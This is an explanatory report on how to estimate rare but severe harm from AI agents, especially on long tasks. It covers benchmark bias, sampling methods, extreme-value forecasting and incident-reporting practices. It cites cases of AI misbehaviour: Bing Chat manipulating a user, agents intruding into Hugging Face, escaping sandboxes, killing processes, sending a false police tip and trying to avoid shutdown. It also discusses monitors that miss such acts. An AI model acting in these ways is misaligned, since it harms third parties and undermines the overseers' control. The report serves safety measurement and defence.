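Results on short or easy tasks don't reliably predict results on the long or hard tasks that a benchmark leaves out. Rabanser's group found that on GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, some models became more consistent as tasks got harder and others became less consistent. They also cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which at its launch in 2023 became hostile or emotional in long conversations and tried to persuade one user to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. A benchmark of single questions would probably have missed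 this behavior, however many questions it contained.

### When tests overstate the risk

Safety testers often want to find the worst an agent can do, so they create conditions that are rare in ordinary use. Their results can then greatly overstate the average risk.

The most common such condition is an attacker. Li and colleagues find that safety benchmarks focus more on risks from outside the agent, such as malicious instructions, than on risks that arise within it. In *BLINDSPOT*, which has an attacker in every run, models behaved unsafely in 22% of full-length runs on average. If one real run in 1,000 met an attacker like that, attacks would cause unsafe behaviour in 0.022% of real runs, a thousandth of the benchmark rate.

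Even after this correction, attacks could more than double the expected harm in the worked example. If each successful attack caused 1,000 units of harm, attacks would add 0.22 units per task.

Testers may also switch off safeguards, as AISI did in its 122-run test. This is reasonable for learning what a model can do, but the results don't apply directly to a product with its safeguards on. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, safeguards cut attempts to break into outside systems by more than 99%.

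Safeguards may reduce the number of harmful acts much more than they reduce the harm. Suppose a filter stops every harmful act in the short tasks of the worked example, but only half of those in the long ones. The filter would stop 92% of all harmful acts but prevent only 50% of the expected harm. To adjust a test result for safeguards the test lacked, evaluators therefore need to know how well those safeguards work against the most harmful acts.

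Benchmarks can also contain too many hard or long tasks. If half of the tasks in the worked example were long, the measured rate of harmful acts would be 1.05%, about nine times the true rate, and the measured harm would be 50 times too high. In METR's suite, 14% of tasks take a skilled person eight hours or more, probably a much larger share than in real use. Long tasks can make up too large a share of the suite for a fair average and still be too few for a precise estimate.

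Weighting benchmark results by the mix of task lengths in deployment corrects for differences in length, but not in difficulty. A benchmark task that takes a person ten hours may be much harder than a typical ten-hour job. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents' discussions centred on tasks that no model had ever solved, whereas few employers would knowingly give an agent hundreds of tasks it cannot do.

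Faulty tests can make agents look riskier than they are. Li and colleagues describe ToolEmu, a benchmark in which even the safest agent made tool-related errors 23.9% of the time. But the researchers confirmed only 68.8% of the identified failures as real-world risks. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser's group removed those tasks, safety scores improved for nearly every agent.

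The remaining 26 tasks measure more fairly whether an agent follows clear instructions, but they are so few that an agent with no violations on any of them could still have an 11% chance of a violation. Removing ambiguous tasks may also have made the test too easy, since real customers often give ambiguous instructions.

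## Estimating rare harm before and during deployment

A benchmark that copies the mix of tasks in real use contains too few long tasks to measure rare harm. Testers can instead group tasks by length, run the long ones far more often than they occur in real use, and correct for this by weighting each group's average harm by its share of real use. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*, and each group a *stratum*.

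### How many tests should be long

For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from a rule that SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, gives with costs included. The number of tests in each stratum should be proportional to

(share of use) × (standard deviation of harm) / √(cost per test)

In the worked benchmark example, long tasks make up 1% of use and have a 2% chance of a 1,000-unit loss, while short ones have a 0.1% chance of a 1-unit loss. A loss of L that occurs with chance p has a standard deviation of L√(p(1 − p)), which gives these figures:

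| | Long tasks | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation of harm | 140 | 0.032 |
| Product of the two | 1.40 | 0.031 |
| Share of tests, if all cost the same | 98% | 2% |
| Share of tests, if long ones cost 100 times more | 82% | 18% |

With 500 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of the estimate is 0.63 units, about three times the true average of 0.201. The best allocation of 500 tests reduces the standard error to 0.064, if every test takes the same resources. Random sampling would need about 49,000 tests to reach that precision.

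Nearly all of this gain comes from running more long tasks. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, part of a text on survey sampling, shows that stratifying a sample helps even when testers keep the natural proportions, but in this example that only lowers the error from 0.632 to 0.626. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with mean squared error at 91% of that of random sampling under natural proportions and about 84% when tests were allocated by estimated spread. Those gains are small because the paper's strata differed far less than the ones in this example.

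The gain also shrinks if long tests are expensive. When they cost 100 times as much as short ones, half the budget for a random sample already goes to them. The best allocation raises that share to over 99%, but this reduces the standard error by only about 30%.

The right split between long and short tests depends on what testers want to estimate. If they want the rate of harmful acts, counting each act equally, and all tests cost the same, about 4% of the tests should be long.

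### Unknown spreads, shares and tasks

The rule requires each stratum's standard deviation, which testers don't know in advance. For repeated questions, *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running a small pilot to estimate the standard deviations, then allocating the remaining tests.

A pilot can miss rare harm. If testers start with 30 long tasks, there is a 55% chance that none includes a harmful act. The estimated standard deviation for long tasks would then be zero, and the rule would assign them no further tests. It is safer to use the largest standard deviation that is still plausible after the pilot. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as results arrive, using Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown and bases the next decision on those values. A stratum with no losses so far should still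 get tests as long as a large spread remains plausible.

The shares of use are a bigger problem, because more tests don't make them more certain. Testers can only measure them by looking at what people ask agents to do.

Tasks that nobody has imagined belong to no stratum, so the estimate counts their harm as zero. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of an unlisted kind that has a 10% chance of causing a 100,000-unit loss. Such tasks add 1 unit to the expected harm per task, five times as much as everything else in the example. A random sample of 30,000 real requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading that many requests takes far fewer resources than running them, though somebody would still have to notice that the request was unusual.

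Strata can be based on features other than length. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines methods that group test cases by a predicted risk score to estimate how often code models fail. An operator could similarly group tasks by permissions, and probably should, because permissions seem to predict severity better than length does.

### Aiming tests at failures

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to individual inputs. Testers choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures, then multiply each result by

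(how often the input occurs in real use) / (how often the testers chose it)

For example, if attackers target one run in 1,000 but half of the test runs include an attack, each attacked run gets a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary run a weight of 1.998.

Importance sampling works badly when testers misjudge where the danger is. Suppose they believe one kind of task is safe, so they give it 0.1% of their tests although it makes up 10% of real use. In 1,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that they run no such task and the estimate omits all of its harm. If they run one and it goes wrong, they multiply its loss by 100.

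Another difficulty is that the method works by causing failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. The intrusion into Hugging Face began in a test, so this concern is realistic.

They also mention *multilevel splitting*, which could suit long runs. Testers divide a rare failure into stages, save the runs that reach each stage, and start new runs from there. If an agent must escape its sandbox, then obtain a password, then enter another system, with a 1 in 20 chance at each stage, the whole sequence happens about once in 8,000 runs. Testers who ran 400 attempts at each stage, or 1,200 in all, could estimate this chance with a standard error of about 40%. Ordinary testing would need about 56,000 complete runs for the same precision. However, multilevel splitting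 requires testers to save and restore the entire environment, and the 40% figure is too optimistic if the few runs that pass a stage aren't typical.

### Forecasting from near failures

Testers may see no failures at all and still have useful information, because some inputs come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast risk in deployments much larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

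1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as real use.
2. For each query, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.6 for a chance of one in a million, −1.9 for one in a thousand and 0.4 for one in two.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the i-th highest as a score that a fraction S = i/(m + 1) of queries exceed, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
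5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert it back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel pattern and give theoretical reasons to expect it.

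Suppose a line fitted to 1,000 test queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and that one query in 1,000 has a p of at least one in a thousand. This tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by ln 2, which is equivalent to taking the square root of p. Each further tenfold increase takes the square root again.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
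|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.18 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 (forecast) |

In the test, even the riskiest query would produce the behaviour only once in a thousand attempts. Among a million queries, at least one would probably produce it in almost half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their underlying base models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that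 fits a lognormal distribution to all the queries.

The remaining 28% of forecasts, which missed by more than a factor of ten, may be very inaccurate. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 28% figure cover the same set of forecasts, the 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

They also forecast *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This is closer to what an operator needs, because many small chances can add up even if no single query is very dangerous. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the lognormal.

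None of these forecasts includes severity. An operator could forecast separately for each level of loss, but the highest levels would have the fewest near failures to learn from.

### When a rare kind of input is missing

The method assumes that the riskiest inputs in deployment resemble the riskiest ones in the test. Suppose one task in 10,000 is a weekend-long project. A test set of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million tasks contains about 100. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, and the line through them can't be used to estimate the risk from weekend projects. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed.

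They divide the forecast's error into three main parts. The first is noise, which tends to make the line too steep when there are ten scores, so the forecast is too high on average. This may be why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low. The second is curvature. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The third comes from a rare, risky kind of input being missing from the test, which always makes the forecast too low.

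Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

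They address this by training the model so that its failures become easier to predict. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They use the test set to forecast the highest deployment scores, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore passes on only the training signals that would lower a task's risk score.

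They tried it in two main settings:

- In a password game, users try to make a language model reveal a secret. The most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to be safer, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it by less than 6.
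- In a gridworld, a simple maze on a grid, about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when they trained the agent only to perform better. When they also applied a correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26.

On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. This reduction is smaller, but those prompts came from real users.

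The training doesn't solve the problem of tasks that testers haven't imagined, because it needs many examples of the rare kind of task, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new tasks of the kinds they had trained on. If testers already know that weekend projects are a separate kind, they can also sample them separately and fit a separate line.

### Trying this on long agent runs

Neither group tested the forecast on long agent runs. Jones and colleagues studied misaligned actions, such as a model trying to avoid being switched off, but only through multiple-choice questions. They caution that a model's answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. Schwarzer and Niekum's password game scores a single token. Their gridworld agent takes a series of actions, but in a small maze that is very different from a software project.

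Cost is an obstacle. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a particular harmful response directly, without generating many responses. An agent can delete a database after thousands of different sequences of actions, so testers would have to estimate the chance of deletion by running the task many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each at $20 a run would cost $2 million, and most tasks with a failure chance well below 1% would still show no failures.

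Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 queries, with at least 100 responses to each. 75% of the time, their forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest query would exceed a 50% chance. They suggest saving money by ending sampling early for queries that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest, since only those ten are used to fit the line.

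A graded score would help more. Schwarzer and Niekum's gridworld score measures how much worse the agent's route is than the best possible one, and training still worked when they estimated each layout's score from one to sixteen attempts. For a real agent, testers might score how many steps it completed towards leaving its sandbox, but they'd have to check that this score tracks the harm they care about.

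### Measuring the worst cases

Expected harm is the same for a thousand small losses as for one large loss with the same total. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, should differ between them. Machine-learning researchers usually call it conditional value at risk, and Schwarzer and Niekum cite work that uses it to train agents to avoid extreme losses.

The average harm of the worst 1% of individual tasks may add no information beyond the overall average. In the worked example, only 0.12% of tasks include a harmful act, so the worst 1% contain all the harm, and their average is exactly 100 times the overall average. The measure becomes useful if an operator applies it to the worst 0.01% of tasks, or to losses added up over a longer period.

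Two hypothetical agents each handle 10,000 tasks a month. One causes an average of two 1,000-unit losses a month, and the other causes a 100,000-unit loss about once every four years.

| | Frequent losses of 1,000 | Rare losses of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per month | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of months | about 6,600 | about 102,000 |

A company that could survive a loss of 20,000 units but not 100,000 should prefer the first agent. It could not learn this from a year of records, because the second agent has a 79% chance of causing no loss that year. Testers would have to use what the agent can access to estimate the largest loss it could cause.

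### Learning from incidents and staged release

After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI wrote new adversarial tests based on the failures it had observed. It says that a useful evaluation should reflect the kinds and lengths of runs that occur in deployment, and that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. That is evidence that the tests measured something relevant, although OpenAI gives no figures.

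OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitoring in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A grade based on potential harm might have been higher.

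A single clean replay is weak evidence that a failure has been fixed. OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat the same action, partly because of randomness and partly because the company can't rebuild the original situation perfectly. If a failure recurs in one replay in five, testers need 14 clean replays to be 95% confident that they have fixed it.

Tests built from incidents also can't show how often failures happen, because they include only cases where something went wrong. The incidents can give some idea of how much remains undiscovered. If 20 of an operator's 50 incidents are each the only one of their kind, roughly 40% of new incidents will probably be of a kind the operator hasn't seen.

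In a staged release, a company gives the agent to a few users, watches what happens and then expands access. Expanding in smaller steps limits the harm from risks too rare to have shown up yet. After 1,000 runs without a harmful act, the chance per run could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, expanding to 10,000 runs would lead to about 30 harmful acts, while expanding to 2,000 would lead to about six. If permissions firmly limit each run's losses to 1,000 dollars, the 30 harmful acts could lose up to 30,000 dollars.

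The calculation fails if the next stage allows longer runs or wider permissions, because the earlier record doesn't cover them. Long runs therefore need their own stages. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so outsiders can't use this to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

Developers can also monitor near failures during the release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability so far and forecasting how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Such monitoring may not be ready for long runs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring and verification for rare events among the field's open problems.

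### The American practices on control incidents

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the controls that ensure human oversight. They define a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

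Several practices would produce the evidence that is now missing. Operators should define in advance what each agent may do, score the severity of incidents, and keep time-stamped, tamper-proof logs detailed enough to reconstruct a run. They should also record blocked actions. Before restarting an agent after an incident, they should check that the improved controls would have caught it, for instance by replaying the incident.

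But these reports would be a poor test of whether long tasks cause most of the harm. The main audience is organisations that run agents on long tasks with limited supervision, so most reports would come from long runs however dangerous short runs are. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused, such as by hiding instructions in a web page. Attacks don't need long runs, so this exclusion probably removes more short runs than long ones.

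TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices for neglecting companies harmed by other people's agents. Its author, a security company co-founder, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. He says that in about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. He wants the affected companies to keep their own logs, which the agent can't alter.

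He also describes long delays in noticing and reporting incidents. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would know that such an incident had occurred but might no longer know how long the run had lasted.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to meet existing legal duties and to voluntarily send them further details of control incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports from the routine exchange of safety information. Formal reports cover only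 events that qualify, so they would mostly omit small losses.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other harmful unintended actions to its main guidance on incidents. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also asked for common formats for incident records, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

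### What an incident record should contain

*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a short international record for AI incidents. It would cover the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond the assignment, the evidence, how people detected and contained the problem, and the effect on others. These fields would help investigators compare cases, but testing whether rare long tasks cause most of the harm also requires measuring task length, loss and the number of runs.

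| Field | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| Expected length in skilled-human time, estimated before the run | A failure can't lengthen it |
| Actual running time and number of actions | The measures of length can disagree |
| When the harmful act began, and when someone noticed | Separates a growing risk from a slow response |
| Loss in dollars, with the possible loss from a near miss kept separate | Severity grades are too coarse |
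| Permissions, spending limits and whether anyone could undo the damage | These may explain an apparent effect of length |
| Human supervision during the run | Long runs may get less of it |
| Number of people and organisations affected | One short run can harm many |
| Cause: an attack, an instruction, a faulty setup or the agent's own departure from its task | Attacks can make short runs harmful |
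| Model version, harness and any flaw shared with other cases | Shows whether 1,000 losses are really one event |
| How the operator found the incident, and how often that method misses one | Corrects for incidents that escape notice |
| Number of runs of each length in the same period | Shows which runs are the longest 1%, and how risky each length is |

The last row includes runs in which nothing went wrong. An operator needs full records of only a random sample of these runs. Medical researchers use a similar design when they compare patients who have a disease with people who don't.

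Suppose an operator records 200 harmful acts, each in a different run, and 60 of them happened in the longest 1% of runs. In a random sample of 2,000 harmless runs, 20 are equally long. The odds of a harmful act are then about 42 times as high in the long runs. Long runs account for 30% of the harmful acts, so they cause most of the harm if their harmful acts are, on average, more than about 2.3 times as harmful as the others.

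Missed incidents could change this result. If the operator's monitoring catches 90% of harmful acts in long runs but only 45% in short ones, each recorded act represents about 1.1 actual acts in long runs and 2.2 in short runs. Correcting for this lowers the long runs' share of harmful acts from 30% to 18%. Long runs would then cause most of the harm only if their harmful acts did, on average, more than 4.7 times as much harm as those in short runs.
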